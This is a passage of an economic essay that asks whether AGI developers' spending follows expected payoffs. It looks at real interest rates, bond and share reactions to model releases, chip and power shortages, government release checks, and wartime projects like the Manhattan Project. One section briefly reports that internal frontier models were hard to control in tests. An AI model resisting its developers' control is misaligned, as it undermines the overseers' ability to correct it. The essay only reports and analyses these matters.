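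Real rates have risen since then. The ten-year real rate was 2.91 per cent on 2 December 2026, 1.06 percentage points higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), and 2.95 per cent the next day (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The record high is 4.41 per cent, from January 2000 (Trading Economics, *10 Year TIPS Yield*, 2026).

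With the values of ρ and γ above, a rate of 2.95 per cent corresponds to growth of just under 2 per cent a year. Chow and colleagues also fitted a line to past real rates and the growth that followed them. Extending that line to today's rate gives growth of about 4 per cent a year, though they warned against taking this estimate too seriously. Neither figure is close to the growth people expect from AGI.

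### What low rates can rule out

This test is much weaker when investors are uncertain. Suppose they see a 10 per cent chance that consumption will grow 30 per cent a year for the next decade, and otherwise expect 2 per cent. Their average forecast is 4.8 per cent, which implies a real rate of 5.8 per cent under the Ramsey rule, but the ten-year real rate should only be about 4 per cent.

A safe bond is most useful to people in futures where they are poorer. If AGI brought 30 per cent growth, they would be so rich that they would hardly notice the repayment. Investors therefore value the bond almost entirely for the 90 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive, and pay about 10 per cent less for it than they would if AGI were impossible. On a ten-year bond, that adds about one percentage point to the annual interest rate. Faster growth under AGI would add almost nothing more.

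| Chance of 30 per cent growth for a decade | Average expected growth | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 4.8 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 7.6 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 16.0 per cent | 9.3 per cent |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is likely within ten years. They are almost no evidence about whether investors see a 2 per cent chance of it, because that would raise rates by only about 0.2 percentage points, and ordinary news moves them by more. Yet a 2 per cent chance was enough to justify the $10 billion programme in our first example. The expected-payoff hypothesis needs only a small chance of a very large prize, and investors could believe in such a chance without a noticeable effect on rates.

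Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from a more detailed model. In their model, long-run growth averages about 7 per cent a year, but it is so uncertain that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points.

### Who sets the price of a safe bond

The Ramsey rule treats everyone as one person, but AGI might make some people rich and others poor. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca describes an economy in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. In this economy, AI moves wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets, while people who hold safe bonds may expect to lose their wages and so save more.

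Chow and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that rich people have the most influence on prices, so the rate should mostly reflect what the winners want, and that growth of 30 per cent would have to benefit almost everyone. The first reply is weaker if the winners keep their money in AI shares and leave safe bonds to others. Economists' models differ even on the direction of the effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had earlier found that interest rates would rise substantially before AGI if the wealthiest households were going to control the most AI labour.

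Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if AI mainly creates new kinds of goods, people might prefer to save until they can buy them.

Another reply is that investors who expect AGI may be unable to move the market. A fund manager sure that AGI will arrive in 2035 might have to hold a losing bet for years, and clients could withdraw their money long before it paid off. A bet on extinction is even harder to profit from, because it pays off only if other investors become frightened before extinction happens. Households that expect AGI to make them rich can't correct the price either, because no bank will lend to them against that expectation at the government's interest rate.

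So far, though, the bet on rising real interest rates would have paid off. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973 per cent, the highest for that maturity since 2001 (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). A similar bond bought at a real yield of 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022 would have lost about a quarter of its price after inflation. This doesn't show that the market underestimated AI in 2022, because rates can rise for many other reasons.

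### Why real rates rose in 2026

Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September came from real rates rather than higher expected inflation. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thought investors might be expecting a productivity boom from AI (Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Share prices and bond yields rose together until mid-August, according to *Where will the global bond rout hit growth and equities*, as we would expect if investors were becoming more optimistic about growth.

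AI companies' borrowing is another possible cause of higher interest rates. Economists at AMRO, a research organisation for East Asian governments, studied 14 new bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between 2023 and 2026. On announcement days, ten-year real yields rose by about 0.031 percentage points more than on other days (Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026)). If none of these rises reversed, they would add up to 0.43 points over almost four years. The true effect could be larger, since investors may have expected the deals. But borrowing for data centres can push up interest rates even if none of the bond buyers believe in AGI.

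Yields rose more at short maturities, which is evidence against AGI as the main cause. Over the year to December, the two-year government yield rose by 1.34 percentage points and the ten-year yield by 0.96. Investors who expected growth to explode in the 2030s would demand a higher yield on ten-year bonds but hardly any more on two-year bonds. A rise in short-term yields is much more typical when investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, as investors did in late 2026, when consumer prices were rising by about 4 per cent a year.

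### Bond yields around new models

The level of interest rates has too many causes to reveal much about AI. A more precise test is how rates move when investors learn something new about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) measures how government bond yields changed around the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It compares yields 15 or 30 trading days before each release with yields the same number of days after it.

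Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, chance alone would have produced a result this large about 4 per cent of the time with the shorter window and 13 per cent with the longer one.

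They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17. Chance would have produced that result less than 1 per cent of the time with the shorter window and 4 per cent with the longer one.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. However, under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise on good news about AI. If Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model is right, each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have needed to start with a yearly chance of at least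 2.9 per cent. That would have raised real rates by about 2.9 points, but the ten-year real rate was only 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022.

The total fall is also hard to believe. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by three points if they had lasted, but the ten-year real rate was slightly higher in December 2025 than at the end of 2022. Either most of the falls were temporary or something else pushed rates up by about three points.

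Other explanations, such as Maresca's inequality argument, allow yields to fall while investors become more optimistic. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI's gains go to rich people, who save most of them, leaving more money available to lend. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this last idea, because the cost of insuring against an American default barely changed around the releases.

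*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) applies a similar method to open models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi report that it found yields rose around releases of open models and fell around releases of closed ones. This would fit the inequality explanation if investors expect closed models to concentrate the profits and open models to spread them.

We should be cautious about all of these results because there were so few releases. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi found that no single release was responsible for the pattern, but it was no longer statistically significant when they left out certain groups of two or three. Even if the pattern is real, it shows only that investors react to AI news, not how much they think AGI would be worth to a developer.

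### Share prices when spending rises

Shares seem a more natural place to look for the value of AGI, because they give their owners part of a company's profits. But Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much more around model releases than around random dates.

AGI could lower share prices even if it made profits grow faster, because investors might also require a higher return. Suppose a company's profits grow 2 per cent a year and investors require a return of 7 per cent. Its shares are worth 1/(0.07 − 0.02), or 20, times its profits. If AGI raised profit growth to 7 per cent and the required return to 15 per cent, the shares would be worth 1/(0.15 − 0.07), or 12.5, times its profits, a fall of more than a third.

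Shareholders' reactions to spending plans are easier to interpret, because a company that raises its budget is claiming that the extra investment will pay off. When Meta raised its spending forecast in late April 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said the money would help bring "personal superintelligence" to billions of people. Ehsan reports in *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* that Meta's shares fell 9.25 per cent the next day. Alphabet, which reported its results on the evening of Meta's announcement, had more than doubled its quarterly capital spending, and its shares rose.

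Unlike Meta, Alphabet had a large cloud backlog. Investors seem to have been much more willing to pay for data centres that customers had already agreed to use than for Meta's hopes of superintelligence. But this is one comparison on one day, and both companies announced other news at the same time. Meta was worth well over $1 trillion, so the fall cost its shareholders more than $90 billion. They were probably reacting to more than the extra $10 billion that Meta planned to spend.

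Shareholders also cannot always stop spending they dislike. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, and Meta kept its spending plans. If the hypothesis is about what the people who set the budget expect, a fall in the share price shows that shareholders disagree with them, not that the hypothesis is wrong.

### The sell-off in autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 per cent, leaving it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

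Worries about a company's ordinary business or about future taxes could lower its share price without changing anyone's opinion of AGI. A company might be worth $1.5 trillion, with $1 trillion coming from its ordinary business and $500 billion from a 5 per cent chance of a $10 trillion payoff from AGI. If investors cut that chance to 4 per cent, the company's value falls by $100 billion. It falls by the same amount if they think the ordinary business is worth 10 per cent less, or if they expect a new tax to take a fifth of the payoff.

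Bond yields could help separate these explanations, because investors who gave up on explosive growth should accept lower real rates. Yields fell sharply in October, but MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes this to panicked investors moving money from AI shares into safer government bonds, which happens in most sell-offs. In the week of 5 November, the fall in shares had almost no effect on long-term yields. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that government deficits, not AI, had driven yields up. The ten-year real yield then rose from 2.63 per cent on 6 November to 2.92 per cent ten days later (EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026)).

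Anthropic successfully sold shares during the sell-off, which shows that investors had not lost all faith in AI developers. The sell-off is better evidence that investors had become less confident about returns over the next few years and about who would pay for the data centres than that they had changed their minds about AGI.

### What a $1.5 trillion valuation requires

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the price of its public share sale. The annual profit this implies for 2036 depends on the yearly return investors require, assuming that the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares before then, and that its shares are worth 20 times its annual profit that year.

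| Required yearly return | Value needed in 2036 | Annual profit needed | Share of world labour income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $3.9 trillion | $195 billion | 0.4 per cent |
| 15 per cent | $6.1 trillion | $303 billion | 0.6 per cent |
| 20 per cent | $9.3 trillion | $464 billion | 0.9 per cent |

The last column compares the profit with the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. To justify its price, Anthropic would need a profit equal to less than 1 per cent of that sum. If 30 per cent of its revenue were profit, it would need revenue of $650 billion a year to earn the profit in the first row. It would reach this if its revenue, which grew twelvefold in 2025, grew by 25 per cent a year from its third-quarter rate. These numbers would be enormous for any company, but investors could expect them without believing in AGI.

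The valuation looks low for anyone who expects AGI soon. If by 2036 AI does half of the world's paid work and Anthropic keeps 5 per cent of the value of that work as profit, it would earn $1.25 trillion a year. The company would then be worth $25 trillion in 2036, or $9.6 trillion today at a 10 per cent required return. A price of $1.5 trillion therefore implies at most a 16 per cent chance of this outcome, and less if the company would be worth anything otherwise.

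But if Anthropic would keep only 1 per cent, the same price could reflect a chance of up to 78 per cent. The share price can show at most the probability of AGI multiplied by the share Anthropic would keep. An investor who thinks AGI is nearly certain but that competition will destroy the profits could pay the same price as one who thinks AGI is unlikely but would make Anthropic the richest company in history.

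In 2025 the investment manager PIMCO made a similar calculation for the whole industry, estimating that $200 billion of spending on servers could serve about 4.9 billion monthly users. If each brought in $20 a month, AI companies would earn about $1.2 trillion a year. If all of this came from replacing American workers, labour's share of national income would fall by four percentage points, almost as much as the five-point fall between 2000 and 2010, when companies moved much of their manufacturing abroad. PIMCO concluded that investors were counting on AI to create new products as well as to cut wage bills. But $1.2 trillion is only 2.4 per cent of world labour income.

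The Wachters used the value of the whole stock market to estimate how likely investors think further AI booms are. They put the chance of another 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity at about 4 per cent a year after 2030, or roughly a one in three chance of at least one jump in ten years. So investors appear to be paying for a chance of very large gains, but the estimate also depends on the Wachters' own guess about the years up to 2030.

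### Why shares and bonds can disagree

Aldasoro and colleagues found a gap between AI companies' share prices and their loan rates. This doesn't have to mean that shareholders and lenders disagree about the future, because lenders gain nothing from AGI beyond repayment.

A hypothetical company owes $100 billion. It has a 2 per cent chance of building AGI and being worth $20 trillion, an 88 per cent chance of being worth $1 trillion, and a 10 per cent chance of failing and being worth $50 billion. If we ignore interest and assume that investors care only about the average payoff, its debt is worth $95 billion and its shares $1.19 trillion. If the chance of AGI doubles to 4 per cent and the chance of being worth $1 trillion falls to 86 per cent, the shares rise by 32 per cent, to $1.57 trillion. The debt is still worth $95 billion, because the chance of failure has not changed.

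Calm debt prices therefore show only that lenders do not expect many failures. If lenders would lose 60 per cent of their money in a default, the hyperscalers' credit spread of just under 0.8 percentage points would compensate them for a default risk of about 1.3 per cent a year.

Andrews and Farboodi's data fit this explanation. The extra interest companies paid over the government's rate rose significantly around model releases that made AGI look further away, and fell only slightly around releases that made it look closer. Lenders seem to have treated disappointing progress as a threat to repayment and had little to gain from good news.

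## Limits set by chips, electricity and rules

In 2026 the largest companies building AI data centres could still raise the money they wanted, but they could not always buy enough chips and electricity. A *supply limit* exists when a buyer would pay for more at the current price but suppliers cannot deliver it in time.

The effect of a supply limit on spending depends on whether suppliers raise their prices. Suppose the payoff from AGI rises and developers want to spend 50 per cent more on chips, but the factories can't make any more this year. If chipmakers raise prices by half, spending rises by 50 per cent and the amount of computing stays the same. If they keep their prices, spending stays the same too, and the waiting list gets longer. Both happened in 2026, with prices rising for memory chips and waiting lists growing for the processors that TSMC makes.

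### Paying more for the same computers

Microsoft (2026) forecast in April that it would invest about $190 billion in 2026, including roughly $25 billion for higher component prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the total was 61 per cent more than in 2025, which implies that Microsoft spent about $118 billion that year. If the $25 billion measures the change in prices since then, the same equipment would have cost $165 billion at 2025 prices, a rise of 40 per cent, and more than a third of the extra spending would have bought no extra computing.

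Accounting changes can also make spending appear to fall. In July Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex figure to about $175 billion, but according to CFO Dive this was only because it changed how it accounts for its buildings, which moved some future leases out of capex.

Memory makers benefited most from the higher prices. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that Samsung's margin reached a record 72 per cent, that SK Hynix's revenue rose 198 per cent in a year, and that Samsung expected the AI memory shortage to worsen in 2027.

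Amazon attributed the whole $20 billion increase in its 2026 spending forecast to the cost of memory. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* puts the rise in the four largest companies' forecasts between January and July at about $100 billion. Higher prices could explain about half of that rise, counting Amazon's $20 billion, Microsoft's $25 billion and most of Meta's $10 billion increase in April. The hyperscalers' rising budgets are therefore weaker evidence of growing ambition than they seem.

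These companies' reaction to the price rise suggests that they were short of equipment. A company that has already bought every chip worth having should buy fewer when chips get more expensive. Microsoft kept expanding when prices rose by about 15 per cent, which makes sense if each extra computer was worth much more to it than the old price. But its customers' demand was also growing, which would have made more computers worth buying even without an earlier shortage.

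Google offers clearer evidence that supply was limiting spending. In July it raised its spending forecast by $15 billion at the midpoint, mainly because suppliers were delivering capacity faster. If Google had already been spending as much as it wanted, faster deliveries would have given it little reason to spend more.

Microsoft has repeatedly underestimated how long the shortage would last. In mid-2025 it expected supply to improve during the financial year ending in June 2026. By October 2025 it had dropped that forecast, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, admitted "We know we're behind" (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). In April 2026 it expected the shortage to last at least until the end of the year.

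While supply is short, Microsoft has to divide new equipment between cloud customers, its own products, research and the replacement of old servers. Training therefore competes for chips with customers who would pay for them immediately. A developer that valued AGI highly enough could still outbid them, so a shortage limits the whole industry's spending on computing much more than one determined developer's spending on training. It hardly limits individual training runs, which are small by comparison.

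### How a chipmaker's caution limits its customers

TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and most other designers of AI processors. A new generation of its technology takes five to seven years to develop and bring into mass production, so its output in 2026 depends on decisions it made years earlier. Its capital spending was roughly flat after 2021 and fell in both 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT's release. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that this made the company a "de facto brake" on AI construction.

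In January 2026 an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, about the danger of an AI bubble. According to the transcript of the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei replied that he was "very nervous" because careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for the company. He said he had spent three or four months asking cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and had checked that they could afford their plans.

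By July he was more confident, but he still did not take customers' forecasts at face value. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said he believed each customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Sincere forecasts, like the hyperscalers' building plans, can add up to more than the market needs, so TSMC makes its own estimate and checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage.

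| 2026 earnings call | Forecast growth in TSMC's 2026 sales | Planned capital spending for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30 per cent | $52 billion to $56 billion |
| July | Slightly above 40 per cent | $60 billion to $64 billion |
| October | About 44 per cent | $60 billion to $64 billion |

TSMC's capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025, so even the January plan was a large increase. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) shows that a higher sales forecast did not automatically lead to a bigger budget. The company may still have been expanding as fast as it could.

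TSMC found manufacturing equipment hard to get in October and expected chips to be even scarcer in 2027, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

A foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) can have good reasons to build less than its customers want. In our earlier example, a company that expected to need between 100 and 200 data centres, and feared a shortage more than a surplus, wanted 180. A foundry that expects the same range of demand may worry more about idle factories. If an unused factory costs it three times as much as a missed sale, it should make enough chips for only 125 data centres. If the expected payoff from AGI grew and the foundry's customers feared a shortage twice as much, they would want about 189 data centres but still get chips for 125.

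A missed sale may be costly for TSMC, which had a gross margin of 67.7 per cent in the second quarter. But Wei said that switching to another chipmaker takes about five years, and customers who cannot easily switch will usually wait. An order that TSMC cannot fill this year may therefore become a sale next year.

Higher prices would normally give a supplier both a reason to expand and the money to do it. Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin, but said TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. Instead, TSMC works with them to allocate its wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts chips. Customers' belief in AGI therefore has less effect on how many factories TSMC builds than it would if the chips went to the highest bidder. A customer confident enough in AGI could offer to pay for a factory in advance,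 which would remove much of TSMC's risk. Such an offer would be good evidence for the expected-payoff hypothesis.

TSMC's forecasts also show how long AI can keep growing faster than the chip industry. In January it expected its total sales to grow by about 25 per cent a year between 2024 and 2029, close to the 22 per cent long-run growth that Davidson assumed for world spending on AI computation. It expected sales of AI processors to grow by more than 50 per cent a year. At those rates, AI processors would go from less than a fifth of its sales in 2025 to nearly half in 2029. After that, sales of AI processors could not keep growing faster than the rest of the business for much longer.

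### Electricity and local permission

When Wei asked cloud companies about electricity, they told him that they had planned their supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. They had a reason to say so, since they wanted TSMC to build more factories. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said on a podcast that his problem was a lack of powered buildings to put chips in. By October 2026 TSMC had sent its own team to the United States to check power supplies and construction, and still concluded that demand for chips exceeded supply.

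Some evidence suggests that electrical equipment is delaying projects. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as saying that delivery dates for power transformers had stretched to as late as 2029 and that only about 5 of 16 announced gigawatts of American data centres were under construction. This is one investor's remark, and companies sometimes announce projects they never intend to build quickly.

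The wait for a grid connection is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of electricity. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $530 million, compared with the $10 billion to $15 billion a year that Amodei gave as the total cost of a gigawatt of computing. Tripling the price of electricity would add only about 7 to 11 per cent to the total. But if $30 billion of chips sat unused for a year waiting for a grid connection, they would lose about $7.5 billion in value at the depreciation rate the Wachters assumed. A company should therefore delay buying chips until it knows when it can switch them on, however much it thinks AGI is worth.

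The need for local permission can cause similar delays. Ma reports that voters are pushing back against data centre construction and that hyperscalers are running out of political capital. People who live near a data centre may face noise and higher electricity bills without sharing in its owner's profits. A developer can offer them money or build elsewhere, and a larger expected payoff from AGI would justify a larger offer. But if many places refused at once, spending would depend on local politics as well as on the payoff.

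### Government checks before release

A government can also limit what a developer does with a model after training it. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

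These measures can make training less profitable, though they do not cap it. If a model earns most of its money in the six months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day delay could cost about a sixth of its sales. The loss would be smaller if every developer had to wait, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. A developer that expected the government to block its best models entirely would have a much stronger reason to spend less.

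The withdrawal had no obvious effect on Anthropic's spending. Its computing bill rose 78 per cent in the following quarter, though the company had signed many of the contracts before June.

### Whether to stop training stronger models

Developers have also set limits for themselves. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, partly because it saw little benefit in stopping while its competitors continued. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

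In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

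Stopping would not necessarily contradict the expected-payoff hypothesis, because the payoff can include harm. Suppose there is a chance q that AGI goes badly wrong, in which case the developer gets no prize and loses an amount L. Its effective prize is then

(1 − q) · sV − q · L

On the earlier square-root curve, a developer with a $1 trillion prize should spend $25 billion if there is no chance of disaster. The table shows its best budget if a disaster would also cost it $1 trillion. The last column assumes that if this developer fails, a rival will build AGI with the same chance of disaster.

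| Chance of disaster | Best budget if nobody else would build AGI | Best budget if a rival would build it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| 20 per cent | $9 billion | $16 billion |
| 50 per cent | Nothing | $6.25 billion |

The developer should spend more in the last column because holding back would not prevent the disaster. This matches the reason TIME reported for Anthropic's change of policy. A binding agreement between developers could therefore sharply reduce spending without changing anyone's opinion of AGI's value or danger.

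The calculation depends on whose losses count. Because of limited liability, a developer's shareholders would not bear most of the losses from a worldwide catastrophe, so an employee who worries about everyone's losses could reasonably want to stop when shareholders would want to continue. If employees or founders with those concerns set the budget, it might still maximise an expected payoff, but one that counts everyone's losses rather than only the company's.

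As with the probability of AGI, someone who chooses the chance and cost of a disaster after seeing the budget could justify any amount, including zero. A better test is whether a larger prize would change the decision. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster and no rivals, the developer in the table should spend nothing for a $1 trillion prize but $6.25 billion for a $2 trillion one. A developer that had sincerely promised not to train until its safeguards were ready would spend nothing in either case. This restraint would contradict the hypothesis, because the rule would set the budget whatever the payoff.

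If Anthropic stopped training stronger models, the change might be hard to see in its accounts at first. It has already committed to paying for most of its computing, and it could use the same chips for safety experiments or to serve customers. Its compute bill would hardly change until it had to decide how much more to order.

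## State-funded races: the atomic bomb, the Moon and battleships

A government can tax its citizens, so it has less reason than a company to fear bankruptcy or depend on lenders. If the expected payoff determines spending on a new technology anywhere, it should do so when a rich country thinks its safety depends on winning a race. The United States raced Germany to the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union to the Moon, and Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War. In all three races, the people who wanted to spend the money had to get it from others.

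### How the bomb budget grew

The American government made its first payment for atomic research, $6,000, in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A committee had advised it to buy graphite and uranium oxide even though success was uncertain. At that point, President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to make sure Germany did not get an atomic bomb first.

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told Roosevelt what British scientists had found and what a bomb might cost. Atomic Archive recounts that Roosevelt told him to move as quickly as possible, but not to start production without asking again. The following March, Bush wrote in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that the explosive would apparently be more powerful than he had thought, that a bomb would need less of it, and that production looked more certain. He thought the country might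 be in a race, but knew nothing about the German programme. Roosevelt (1942) replied two days later in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* that time was "very much of the essence".

Roosevelt approved full-scale factories on 28 December 1942. Bush's report had itemised $500 million in costs, but the government eventually invested more than $2 billion (Atomic Archive). The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives an earlier estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, roughly one-fifteenth of the final cost.

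Up to this point, each improvement in the odds brought more money, as the directional version of the hypothesis predicts. Very few people had to agree. OSTI, the Energy Department's office for technical documents, lists the group that advised Roosevelt on uranium policy: Bush, the chemist James Conant, the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff.

Spending reached $100 million a month by mid-1944. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, with the highest spending in 1944. The Congressional Research Service counts $2.2 billion up to 1946, and puts the project at 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year. It treats 1946 as the peak, which is probably wrong, since Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows monthly expenses falling rapidly after autumn 1945. But the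 GDP share is about right, because a full year at $100 million a month would have cost roughly 0.5 per cent of GDP in 1944.

Cotra's figure for the whole Manhattan Project, 1.7 per cent of one year's GDP, is about right for 1941. American GDP grew so much during the war that the same $2.2 billion was only about 1 per cent of it in 1945.

### Whether the bomb was worth more

Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, described the project's payoff as a weapon that should help win the war "more quickly with a saving in American lives and treasure". Groves managed the project, so he was not neutral, but the figures support him. The United States spent about $83 billion on defence in the year to June 1945, or $227 million a day, and the bomb cost less than ten days of that spending. A one in ten chance of ending the war 100 days sooner would have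 justified the bomb on financial grounds alone, without counting the lives saved or the danger of a German bomb.

The planners also paid for several ways of making the explosive because they didn't know which would work. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that about 80 per cent of the money went on factories for uranium and plutonium, and only 4 per cent on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the weapons. Two uranium plants cost $512 million and $478 million, and the plutonium works at Hanford cost $390 million.

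Suppose each of these three methods had an even chance of working, independently of the others. Two methods would give a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, and a third would raise it to 87.5 per cent. Paying $390 million for the extra 12.5 percentage points makes sense if the bomb is worth more than about $3.1 billion, which was two weeks of war spending. So a payoff maximiser could choose duplication that looks wasteful.

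The summer of 1944 seems to contradict the hypothesis, because spending was at its height while confidence was falling. Atomic Archive reports that one uranium plant kept breaking down, the other lacked a usable filter, and Hanford did not have enough fuel.

But a payoff maximiser ignores money it has already spent. A $2 billion project with an 80 per cent chance of success would be worth starting if the bomb were worth at least $2.5 billion. If the chance fell to 40 per cent once half the money was spent, finishing would still be worthwhile at that value, because the remaining cost would also have halved, to $1 billion.

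### Secrecy and the missing vote

Congress normally decides how much a department may spend after its committees have questioned the officials requesting the money. The War Department avoided most of this process when it funded the atomic bomb. The money came from the army engineers' budget and a general fund for speeding up production, according to *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). Robert Patterson, the department's second most senior official, had told a few members of Congress about the project "in a general way" in secret sessions.

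In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a blank cheque for the atomic bomb, though they knew almost nothing about the work. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says that Congress authorised $800 million that year in an innocuous clause, and that only eight legislators knew what the money was for.

A year later, some members of Congress were less willing to accept this arrangement. The project employed 120,000 people, and members had heard rumours of waste and expensive housing. The department had already refused to let a Senate committee visit Hanford. In February 1945 Patterson told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he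 learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and inviting two senators and two congressmen to visit the main sites.

Because of secrecy, Congress lacked the information it needed to judge the payoff and had no real chance to refuse. The members who approved the money trusted the president and the army in wartime. The Manhattan Project therefore supports the expected-payoff hypothesis, but under unusual conditions. The people who believed in the payoff controlled the money, and the war already cost a hundred times as much as the project, so funding it took little from anything else.

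Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the race, but by then the army intended to use the bomb against Japan. Spending fell only after the factories were running and the war was over.

### What Kennedy was paying for

John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. In a White House meeting he recorded in November 1962, Kennedy said that the Soviets had made space "a test of the system" and that he was "not that interested in space" (NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*). The prize was evidence for the rest of the world that American democracy worked better than communism. Nobody could put a dollar value on that, so we can't calculate what budget would have maximised the expected payoff.

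The meeting was about whether to ask Congress for about $400 million more that year. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, wanted the money for Apollo, while NASA's head, James Webb, feared that an all-out push would damage other programmes that Apollo needed. Kennedy let the request wait until the next budget.

More money would probably not have brought the landing forward. According to NASA's history of the meeting, the lunar lander could not have been ready before summer 1969 because its designers had technical problems that money could not solve. Holmes's successor, George Mueller, saved time by cutting the number of test flights. If extra money hardly improved the odds of an earlier landing, Kennedy had little reason to spend it, however much he valued the landing.

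Unlike the bomb project, Apollo needed Congress to vote publicly on its funding every year. The table uses the annual figures in *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history. American fiscal years ended on 30 June at the time, so the July 1969 landing came just after the last year shown.

| Fiscal year | Apollo funding | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $160 million | 0.1 per cent |
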